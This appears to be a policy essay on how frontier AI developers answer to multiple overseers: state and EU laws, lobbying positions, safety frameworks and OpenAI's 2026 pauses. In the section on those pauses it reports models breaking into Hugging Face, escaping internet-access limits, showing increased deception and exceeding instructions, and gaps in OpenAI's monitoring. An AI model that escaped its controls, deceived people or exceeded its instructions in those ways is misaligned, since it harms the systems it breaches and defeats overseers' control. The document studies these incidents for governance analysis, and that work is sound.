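Imagine a developer that has to say how it uses outside testers. It could write that two independent teams will each test every new model for four weeks before release, or it could promise "appropriate external testing". Suppose that in a hurried year there is a one in five chance that it releases a model after only two weeks of testing. With the precise promise, an Attorney General would almost certainly be able to prove a violation, say with a probability of 0.9. With the vague one the probability might be 0.05. At California's maximum of $1 million, the expected fine is

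- precise promise: 0.2 × 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $180,000
- vague promise: 0.2 × 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The testing is the same in both cases, but the company saves $170,000 by being vague. This is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the fine alone is a weak motive for vagueness. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit would hurt more, and both are also more likely when a breach is easy to prove. California offers no legal reward for precision to offset these risks.

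Companies' existing safety frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted all its peers' best practices would have scored 54 per cent, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions as serious as pausing development.

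Stelling and colleagues observe that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under California's law. That isn't evidence that the fines made the frameworks vague. All twelve companies had published frameworks before the law took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI had done so as early as 2023, so there must have been other causes, such as competition and real uncertainty about which safeguards will be needed. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. The argument supports at most the claim that liability gives companies a further reason to stay vague. A researcher could test this by comparing versions from before and after January 2026. The study scored whether a commitment appears in a framework, so it can't show how well a company carries it out.

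The state laws also make precise commitments less risky, because a developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the four weeks of testing become inconvenient, the company can amend the commitment before breaking it. Publishing the justification may be embarrassing, but the change brings no fine. This should make companies a little more willing to make specific promises, though promises that are so easy to withdraw are worth less to an overseer.

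An overseer who wants detailed promises and a prosecutor who punishes broken ones make additive demands under the test, because a developer can satisfy both by making an exact promise and keeping it. The difficulty is in the incentives, which the test doesn't measure. In Koppell's terms, transparency conflicts with liability, because the more a company reveals about its intentions, the more it may be penalised for. Incident reports create the same tension. According to act legal, European data protection law eases it for data breaches, because notifying the regulator doesn't automatically lead to a sanction.

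The tension over frameworks exists inside each state's law. California's Attorney General enforces both the duty to publish a framework and the duty to follow it, so a developer would face the problem even if New York, Illinois and the EU had no rules. Removing overseers would not help, but changing what one of them may demand could, and New York has come close to doing so. The New York State Senate's text of an earlier version of the RAISE Act required a company's safety protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. The amended law requires only a description "in detail". Another of Gounardes's bills, according to the Senate's text, would have New York's regulator set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. A framework too vague to meet those standards would then itself be a violation, so writing a vague one would no longer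 be the safe choice for a developer.

### The federal government and the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. According to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, the order works through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act shortly afterwards.

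The national government's order opposes duties that the states enforce, but both of its instruments act on the states, not on developers. A developer that files a report in California disobeys no federal instruction, and one that refuses to file breaks Californian law and cannot cite the order as a defence. Because the order requires nothing of developers, anything that satisfies the state duty also satisfies the order.

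A successful lawsuit wouldn't leave a developer with contradictory duties, because California's law doesn't apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it. The developer's state duty would shrink or disappear, and it would have one overseer fewer. The law also gives way where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If such a contract forbade a company to disclose anything about a military version of its model, the company could leave that version out of its Californian filings. A developer may therefore be able to reduce its state duties through its federal contracts, though the word "strictly" suggests that courts should read the exception narrowly.

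Until a court rules, the developer has to build a system for quarterly summaries and 72-hour reports without knowing whether it will need one, so it may be tempted to build it cheaply. That could make its safety work worse even though the two governments' demands are formally compatible.

The federal proposals also resemble the state laws more than the hostility between the two sides suggests. Mondaq (2026) reported that the December order had not displaced the states' approach, and that the voluntary scheme in a later order resembles it. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would override certain state laws on AI development for three years, but it would also require transparency reports, a published framework and reports of critical safety incidents, much as California does. The dispute is largely over who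 should supervise developers. In Koppell's terms, it is closest to a conflict between controllability (following a superior's wishes) and responsibility (following the law), although the president is not a private company's superior. He can influence a company as a customer and as a political ally or opponent, but for now the company must obey state law.

### How many pairs are contradictory

Of the ten pairs compared here, one is identical, five are nested and three are additive. The tenth, American secrecy and European access, would be contradictory only if the EU made no exception for classified material. Ten pairs are not a representative sample, and someone else might divide the duties differently. But the last four were chosen because they looked most likely to clash, and even they do not put two written duties in conflict in the ordinary course of business.

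If most pairs of demands are nested or additive, developers face a burden, but the case for the disorder is weak. ICANN could not serve American interests in the way some members of Congress wanted and also satisfy foreign critics who thought it too American. A frontier developer, by contrast, can usually meet the strictest rule and send the result to every overseer. It therefore matters which overseer has the strictest rule, because that rule sets the company's practice and the looser ones add little beyond filings.

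The test compares duties two at a time, so it can miss duties that are compatible in pairs but impossible as a group. If five reports take 23 hours each, experts with 100 hours to spare can write any two of them, so every pair of duties passes the test, but they cannot finish all five on time.

Comparing statutes also can't show what officials want beyond the text. In the seven-country survey, almost half of the agency heads said that their overseers held different views about the agency's main task, and such views may differ even where the legal rules are compatible. The AI Office and New York's regulator could read the same report and disagree about whether a model is safe enough. If one merely asked for more safeguards than the other, the demands would still be nested. They would conflict if one wanted as many defenders as possible to have a powerful cybersecurity model and the other wanted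 hardly anyone to have it. Evidence of such disagreement would be in the letters and meetings between officials and companies, which are mostly confidential.

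## How developers choose among their overseers

A developer that could satisfy every overseer may still prefer to answer to only some of them. Scholars who warn of loss of control expect an organisation to be freer with many overseers than with one, which is close to the reverse of Koppell's disorder. The public positions that frontier developers have taken on several sets of rules since 2025 give some idea of whether they are trying to weaken oversight or only to avoid repeating the same work.

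### How extra overseers can weaken control

A fifteen-year-old boy's parents live apart. His mother wants him to revise in the evenings, and his father wants him to help in the family shop. When his marks fall, he tells his mother that the shop took up his time, and when the shelves are empty, he tells his father about the exam. He asks the more lenient parent for permission to go to a party. That night, each parent assumes the other is checking when he gets home, and he ends up with more freedom than either would allow him alone.

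An organisation can gain freedom by answering to more than one principal. Schillemans and Bovens cite theorists of delegation such as Terry Moe, who argued in the 1980s that extra principals make an agent harder to control. Each new principal gives the agent another set of wishes to cite against the rest, and another possible ally. An agent may also add principals on purpose, as in Keohane's remark about the clever agent who multiplies its principals.

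Overseers who share responsibility can have a free-rider problem. The political scientist Sean Gailmard analysed it in a 2009 model of several legislators overseeing one government agency. Inspecting the agency takes effort, and the others learn whatever one legislator discovers, so each would rather let somebody else do it.

A simpler model, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma, shows how the number of overseers matters. Suppose *n* overseers all want to know whether a developer ran a test it had promised. The answer is worth *b* to each of them, whoever finds it, and an inspection costs *c* to whoever carries it out, with *c* smaller than *b*. If they can't agree on who should go, each inspects with some probability *p*. They settle at the value of *p* that makes inspecting and waiting equally attractive, which is where the chance that all the others stay at home equals *c*/*b*:

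(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*

The chance that nobody inspects is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals (*c*/*b*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). The results below use illustrative values of *c* = 4 and *b* = 10.

| Overseers | Chance that each one inspects | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 16% |
| 3 | 37% | 25% |
| 7 | 14% | 34% |
| 11 | 9% | 36% |

The last two rows correspond to the seven statutory overseers a large developer has from January 2027 and to its eleven overseers in total. In the model, the first few overseers added cause most of the damage.

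The model is probably too pessimistic about AI. It assumes that overseers value the same answer equally and that each will hear what the others find. An elected Attorney General gets credit only for the cases she brings herself, and much of what the AI Office receives is confidential, so American officials can't count on learning from it. The problem also disappears if a law gives the job to one named body, as Illinois will do when its auditors start work in 2028. Punishment is harder to assign. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (Keohane, 2003) argues that overseers use sanctions sparingly partly because imposing them is often costly. A state that sues a developer pays for the whole case, while every other state benefits from the deterrence.

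Keohane also gives a reason to expect multiple overseers to increase control. In *Accountability in World Politics* (2006), he argues that misconduct is less likely to stay hidden when many groups with different interests are watching. His example is the abuse of prisoners by American forces at Abu Ghraib and Guantánamo, where the reaction abroad kept attention on the issue after a muted response in the United States.

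The two arguments are compatible if what matters is who chooses the overseers. An organisation that recruits its own can recruit lenient ones, but it can't choose which journalists, foreign governments or rival agencies take an interest in it. Legislatures created a large developer's seven statutory overseers regardless of what the developer wanted. The other four, including the British institute and the federal evaluators, depend on its consent. A developer that disliked a voluntary tester's findings could stop granting access, and the tester's staff know this. Loss of control is therefore a more obvious danger with the voluntary arrangements, especially if a company can offer them as a substitute for the binding ones.

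### Signing and refusing the European Code

Meta refused to sign the European Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, called the copyright rules an overreach.

Neither company escaped an overseer through its choice about the Code. The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs, but by refusing, Meta avoided making specific promises that the Commission would consider when setting a fine. xAI accepted those promises for severe risks, the part of the Code that matters most here. Its choice looks more like a dispute about copyright than an attempt to avoid scrutiny of its safety work.

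Meta's refusal does not fit Keohane's remark well, because Keohane assumes that openly rejecting an overseer's claims is difficult. Meta could refuse publicly because the document was voluntary and it still accepted that the law applied.

### OpenAI's requests to the states

In August 2025, while California's SB 53 was still a bill, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. It asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Code or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency, both of which OpenAI had already done.

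Of the two alternatives, the Code is backed by fines far larger than California's, while the federal agreements carry no penalties. A developer could have picked the easier one, so the arrangement would have been only as strict as the federal agreement. Even a developer that relied on the Code would have had to disclose less to the Californian public, because signatories publish only summaries. The state's Attorney General would also have had much less to enforce.

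This is the clearest example of what the loss-of-control theorists describe: a company offered an oversight relationship it had chosen in place of one that a legislature wanted to impose. California still enacted its own duties the following month.

In 2026 OpenAI instead endorsed Illinois's SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", Mondaq reported. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI also released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to meet the requirements of California, New York and Illinois together. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Wired that the company was pushing for similar laws in other states, according to a press report reposted on SoylentNews. Because Illinois's law required an audit, it was stricter than the two before it, so OpenAI was asking other states to adopt the most demanding rule yet.

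The same report suggests that big companies have a less flattering motive, because they gain from requirements they can easily meet and smaller rivals can't. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy at Anthropic, said the law's requirements mirrored what leading developers already did voluntarily. But the audit and most of the paperwork apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which weakens the argument that the law holds back small competitors. The law might still discourage a firm just above that threshold.

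Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, opposed the law. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, said the law would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". This is weak evidence of Google's own view, since a member may disagree with its trade group.

### The split over Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Senate went further than Illinois. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported that senators passed the bill on 24 July with AI rules attached. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rules would require leading developers to undergo an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least once every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development.

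The Massachusetts bill also contains a yearly compliance review much like the one in Illinois, where an auditor checks whether a company kept its promises. The bill's more frequent reviews are a new kind of check, because outside evaluators would judge how dangerous a model is without being limited to the developer's own guidelines. They could conclude that a company kept every promise and that its model was still too dangerous.

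Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI opposed its reviews and wanted states to follow Illinois. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* placed Google on OpenAI's side. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

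Fowler also said that inconsistent rules just mean "confusion", but that is a poor objection to the 120-day reviews. No US state requires such reviews yet, so they would not repeat another state's work, although they might overlap with tests by the British institute or the federal evaluators. They also don't contradict Illinois's law, since a developer could comply with both.

OpenAI also objected that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks lawmakers fear. This is a serious argument, since a defensive tool released three months late may be of little use to a hospital attacked in the meantime. But Ryan's account mentions no requirement that a model pass a review before release. The reviews could still cause some delay, for example if evaluators took up the time of the people who prepare a launch or if a company chose to wait for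 a favourable report, but OpenAI would need to show how much.

As of 20 August, the House and Governor Maura Healey still had to agree to the AI provisions, which Healey had left out of her own proposal. New legislative rules allowed negotiations to continue after the usual July deadline (reporter Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). It is unclear whether the reviews survived the negotiations.

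NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026) reports that Healey called for federal regulation of AI in September. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in that state's House, also thought the federal government should regulate AI, and said he acted only because Congress hadn't. Both may well be right that the danger is national, but a state that waits for Congress is relying on another overseer to do the checking.

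### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic supports strict state rules but has also asked Congress to override some of them. In September 2026, a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices reached the press. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* criticised the bill and reproduced a defence by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs.

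Cimino said that Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety law only with "a very strong federal standard". He favoured common federal rules on disclosing tests and reporting incidents, with states keeping their child protection, whistleblower and ordinary liability laws. He also promised clearer wording to preserve the states' role in setting standards for independent evaluators, the subject of the Massachusetts bill that Anthropic had praised. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard.

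At least one power in the draft goes beyond any state's. Cimino said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards, based on an independent evaluator's assessment. The proposal would take some duties from the states and create a stronger federal sanction. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the department would go to court, because developers would be freer under a federal department that never sued than under three state Attorneys General who occasionally did.

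### Telling the two motives apart

Developers often have good reason to want fewer overseers, because duplicate reports take up experts' time. Choosing which demands to meet first is also an ordinary part of running an international business. Keohane (2008), in *Complex accountability and power in global governance*, advises executives to judge how much support competing demands have, and to respond in line with their organisation's mission and its responsibilities to the wider public.

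Wanting to avoid duplication explains why a company would want a single rule, but not which rule it would choose. If OpenAI had only wanted uniformity in August 2026, it could have urged California, New York and Illinois to copy Massachusetts. The useful comparison is therefore between the single rule a company prefers and the rules it would replace.

| Company and date | Preferred rule | Alternative | Preferred rule is |
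|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | European Code or a federal agreement | California's own duties | Weaker, since a developer could choose the federal agreement |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Illinois's law | California's and New York's laws | Stricter, because of the audit |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Illinois's law | Massachusetts's reviews | Weaker |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Massachusetts's reviews | Illinois's law | Stricter |
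| Anthropic, September 2026 | Its draft federal bill | State rules on disclosure and incidents | Stricter on blocking models, disputed otherwise |

OpenAI's support for Illinois's law fits the innocent reading, but its other two positions fit it less well. Anthropic's record is more favourable up to the federal draft. Whether that draft fits depends on details that Cimino said the company was still revising. Five positions from two companies can't establish a general pattern, and public endorsements don't show what lobbyists asked for in private.

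The comparison also cannot establish why a company prefers one rule to another. OpenAI may sincerely believe that frequent reviews would delay useful defences, and Anthropic may like a strict rule partly because it burdens competitors more. The comparison can show whether duplication is the real complaint. It has to cover enforcement as well as wording, because a demanding rule enforced by an office with one employee may constrain a company less than a modest rule backed by a large fine.

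A federal bill that adopted the Massachusetts reviews and replaced the state versions would be a better test of developers' objections. It would give every developer one set of rules, so a company that still opposed it would have to argue against the reviews themselves.

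## Whether safety documents have become box-ticking

A developer can meet every reporting duty without changing any of its decisions. Evidence from 2026 helps to show whether this is happening. Readers can compare the documents that developers published for the new laws with the companies' voluntary policies. OpenAI also repeatedly stopped training models or held back their release, and explained why. Psychologists had earlier studied whether people think more carefully when they know they will have to explain themselves.

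### How having to explain a decision affects thinking

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on how accountability affects judgment. Accountability could reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on when people learned they would have to explain their judgments and who would hear the explanation.

In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock asked people for their thoughts on subjects such as capital punishment. Some expected to defend their opinions to a listener. Those who knew the listener's politics moved towards the listener's position, while those who didn't considered more sides of the question. In later experiments, people who had already committed themselves to a position mostly used the extra thought to defend it.

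Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to criticise their own reasoning when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they must explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also want accuracy, care how people reach their decisions, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

Working managers can behave differently from laboratory subjects. In Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999), staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

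These findings suggest different predictions for safety frameworks and transparency reports. The American state laws list ten topics that a safety framework must cover. This need not discourage thought, because a company can know the topics without knowing which answers an overseer would like. But the states have so far given hardly anyone the job of judging whether the answers are good enough, so a company has reason to fill each heading with a cautious description of what it already does. The transparency report is due by the day a model is released. Staff have usually decided by then that the model is safe enough, so the report is likely to defend that decision.

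European model reports are due at about the same time, but they must give the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and the AI Office can question those reasons. This should prompt more self-criticism, at least until developers learn what the AI Office tends to accept. On this evidence, several overseers with unpredictable opinions might be better than one with familiar opinions. However, conflicting demands also made Dutch regulators more inclined to procrastinate.

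*Calibrating Public Sector Accountability* (Schillemans, 2016) uses experimental findings to model how accountability could fit an organisation's tasks. A fixed form should work well for a routine task, such as recording when an accident happened and whom it hurt. It should work less well for judging an unfamiliar danger, since the people who wrote the form could not have known what to ask.

All of this extrapolates from individuals to companies. A developer's lawyers could write a cautious document for the overseers while its engineers argued fiercely about the same model, so the documents need checking against what the company does.

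### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the voluntary policy that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and how the company would respond. Its second version came out in April 2025, before any state had a frontier AI law. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its official framework under California's law and as the public summary that the European Code calls for. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

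| Subject | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation of people | Removed from the policy | Included, without danger levels |
| Most dangerous level of cyber or biological ability | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No action stated for that level |
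| Models that only staff use | Covers significant internal agents | Covers internal use "in some cases" |
| A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own, on conditions | No such clause |
| Review | Periodic review of the dangers it tracks | Yearly assessment; material changes published within 30 days |

The compliance document commits OpenAI to more in some respects. It covers much smaller disasters, describes how OpenAI decides which incidents to report, and makes a named Irish subsidiary responsible for following the European Code.

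The 2026 document also brings back persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. The new document has a section on harmful manipulation because the European Code requires signatories to examine it. In that section, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This looks like the conformity we would expect from the experiments, with a company adding a heading because its audience expects one. But OpenAI's admission that its approach is unfinished is more honest than inventing a threshold would have been.

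More seriously, the Frontier Governance Framework omits the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development at the top cyber and biological levels, although the two documents describe the same abilities at those levels in almost the same words. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches one of these levels is "Critical", and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable.

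California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own official framework, so OpenAI's strongest promise is in the document that would be harder for the state to enforce. The state could still act if OpenAI misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, and the confidential framework that the AI Office receives may include more. The comparison shows that OpenAI could satisfy the Californian template without including the promise, but not that it left the promise out to avoid liability.

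### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic made the same division earlier. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's law took effect in January 2026, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as its voluntary policy. According to Anthropic, the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

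Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, sets danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, and AI that dramatically speeds up research. It sets none for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, which the compliance document covers. The voluntary policy does, however, commit Anthropic to a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The company aims to have outside experts review these reports. No state law requires a company to make that overall judgment in public.

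Version 3.0 also weakened Anthropic's earlier commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as public goals, "not hard commitments".

Before California's law took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would ensure companies couldn't quietly abandon their transparency commitments. The law does this by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to their official frameworks. It did not protect the stronger promise that Anthropic made in its voluntary policy and then openly withdrew.

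Separate documents have a reasonable purpose. The Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to human survival, while California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Keeping the documents apart prevents a lawmaker's definition from determining what a company worries about. But overseers then enforce a document the company wrote for them, while the company may make its most important decisions under another one.

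Similar headings are poor evidence that any of these documents is box-ticking. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an example framework that marks which passages come from California's law and which from the European Code (METR, 2025). The framework names the same four risks as OpenAI's compliance document because the Code requires all four. Whether a company commits to anything under each heading is more informative.

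### A disputed promise

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore California law. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as having "High" cyber abilities, the level below "Critical". The group argued that OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI rejected the accusation.

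The Preparedness Framework is ambiguous about which models need safeguards against misalignment. It requires them for "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cyber abilities. But the neighbouring description of the danger says that such a model could get around OpenAI's controls if it also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A critic can read the requirement as covering every model at the High level, while the company can read it as covering only those that also have long-range autonomy.

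This case shows why a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company broke a vague promise, as the earlier argument assumed. Publishing the framework helped, because the watchdog group could quote it against the company.

### What independent scoring found

In their December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues gave twelve companies' frameworks a median score of 18 per cent. They also reported scores for each part of risk management. The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

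| Part of risk management | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identification: finding the risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysis: measuring risks against limits | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The low scores for analysis are partly excusable, because nobody yet knows how to estimate some of these risks well. The low governance scores are harder to excuse, because AI companies could, without any scientific advance, adopt the senior risk officers and internal auditors that banks and airlines have long had. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores are a less reliable guide to a company's practices than to its framework, since a company may have an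 auditor that its framework does not mention.

Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody had yet identified. This fits the prediction that people who work from a form do best on the dangers it lists. The state laws can't have caused this, though, because the frameworks predate them.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks are more useful to a company's own staff than to outsiders scrutinizing the company. A vague document is nearly useless to a prosecutor, but the discussions that go into writing it might still improve how engineers test a model.

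Precise limits can be undemanding too. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared how developers' frameworks analyse and limit risk, and found no published framework for three developers. One threshold it records for xAI is a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK, which tests whether a model's statements contradict its beliefs. An overseer could easily check that limit, but a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would pass.

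The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international panel of experts, considered it too early to judge the effect of such frameworks and rules. Scoring the documents cannot settle this, because the scores don't record what companies decided.

### What prompted the pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped or slowed work on its models several times in the second half of 2026, and its explanations of those pauses are the best public evidence about decisions.

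| When | What OpenAI stopped | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Running frontier models in research clusters, where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| By 10 August | Work on its forthcoming model Astra that fell short of new security rules | Internal tests could not rule out Critical cyber abilities |
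| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on models intended for release; its largest planned training run | Both of the above |
| After 20 September | Training and testing of its most capable models | A model in training had got round the limits on its internet access |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests showed more deception and a tendency to exceed instructions |

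OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons for the August pauses. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the September pause lasted 11 days. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra.

None of these explanations mentions a filing, a question from an official or fear of a fine. Two accidents and two sets of internal tests stopped the work. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), says the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards.

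Overseers may have had more influence than these statements reveal. Companies' letters to the AI Office are confidential, and the European Commission gained its power to impose fines on 2 August, five days before OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level. The timing could be a coincidence, and outsiders can't tell without the correspondence. A company also has reason to describe a pause as its own idea. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the cancelled release part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Ordinary commercial judgment may also have contributed to the decision.

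OpenAI's voluntary policy influenced the August decision. Staff compared Astra with the definition of Critical cyber abilities that the Preparedness Framework had set out more than a year earlier. Without that definition, they would have had to argue about how dangerous was too dangerous while a finished model was waiting.

The policy gave OpenAI less help in deciding what to do next. In 2025 OpenAI had written in it that the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, eleven days after concluding that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising the update.

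The older policy's instruction to halt development was also hard to apply. OpenAI had not ruled out the Critical level, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had not formally classified the model. The Frontier Governance Framework says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not show otherwise. If it had done so here, the older policy would have required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards fit for that level. Instead, OpenAI paused work that fell short of its new security rules and continued some training and testing that met them. Whether this kept the promise depends on whether those rules were strict enough.

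The earlier documents also missed a weakness. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The company had watched the uses it thought most dangerous, but not every use of a model with tools. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it watches. A company that only wanted to look careful would be unlikely to choose such an expensive measure, although OpenAI adopted it after an attack that had become public.

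Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. This suggests that publicly disclosing a failure can prompt a competitor to look for failures of its own, a benefit that a check on one company's paperwork would miss.

OpenAI continued to support safety documentation after the incidents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are reasoned arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move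 to the next stage of development.

Staff must write a document of this kind before they make a decision, so it can change what they decide. That is close to the condition under which Lerner and Tetlock expect self-criticism, provided the reviewers are well informed and willing to reject a weak argument. But the company's own staff and board committee oversee the process, and they have to weigh delays against revenue. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal to work towards.

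### Why the documents promise so little

Many overseers, weak sanctions and competition could each explain why the frameworks commit companies to so little.

Safety frameworks were thin even when companies had few overseers, which suggests that having many overseers isn't the main cause. The Seoul commitments of 2024 offer a rough comparison, because few other duties applied at the time. According to Stelling and colleagues, only twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, so at least four of the 16 original signatories were about ten months late.

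OpenAI also weakened this explanation when it described California, New York and Illinois as developing "harmonized approaches" in its proposals for federal law. A company asking for one federal rule would gain from presenting the state laws as a muddle, so its description is fairly good evidence that they are not. Several sets of legal duties probably do explain why OpenAI and Anthropic wrote separate compliance documents, since Anthropic says it did not want to expand its voluntary policy to cover every obligation.

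Weak sanctions fit the Seoul shortfalls better, because nobody could punish a company for publishing late or publishing something empty. California can now seek fines, and the law firm Steptoe notes that whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue, with the burden of proof shifting to the developer once they make an initial case. But a fine for failing to publish a framework gives companies no reason to publish a demanding one. If weak sanctions are the main cause, the frameworks that companies send to Brussels should improve now that the Commission can impose large fines, while the American ones should stay much the same. Outsiders will struggle to check this because they see only summaries of the European documents.

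Companies themselves cite competition. In its policy, Anthropic attributes the February change to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The Preparedness Framework likewise allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI may do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

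Companies had also been retreating from safety commitments before they had many overseers. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned an early promise about its next safety level when it released Claude 4 Opus. The United States had no binding rules on frontier models at the time. Competition and weak sanctions could each explain this retreat.

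A small model shows how the two are related. Two developers each decide whether to pause for a month to repair their safeguards. A pause by either one lowers a danger they share, which is worth 3 to each. Pausing costs a developer 5 if its rival continues and 1 if both pause. The first developer's results, in invented units, are:

| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 |
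| It continues | 0 | 3 |

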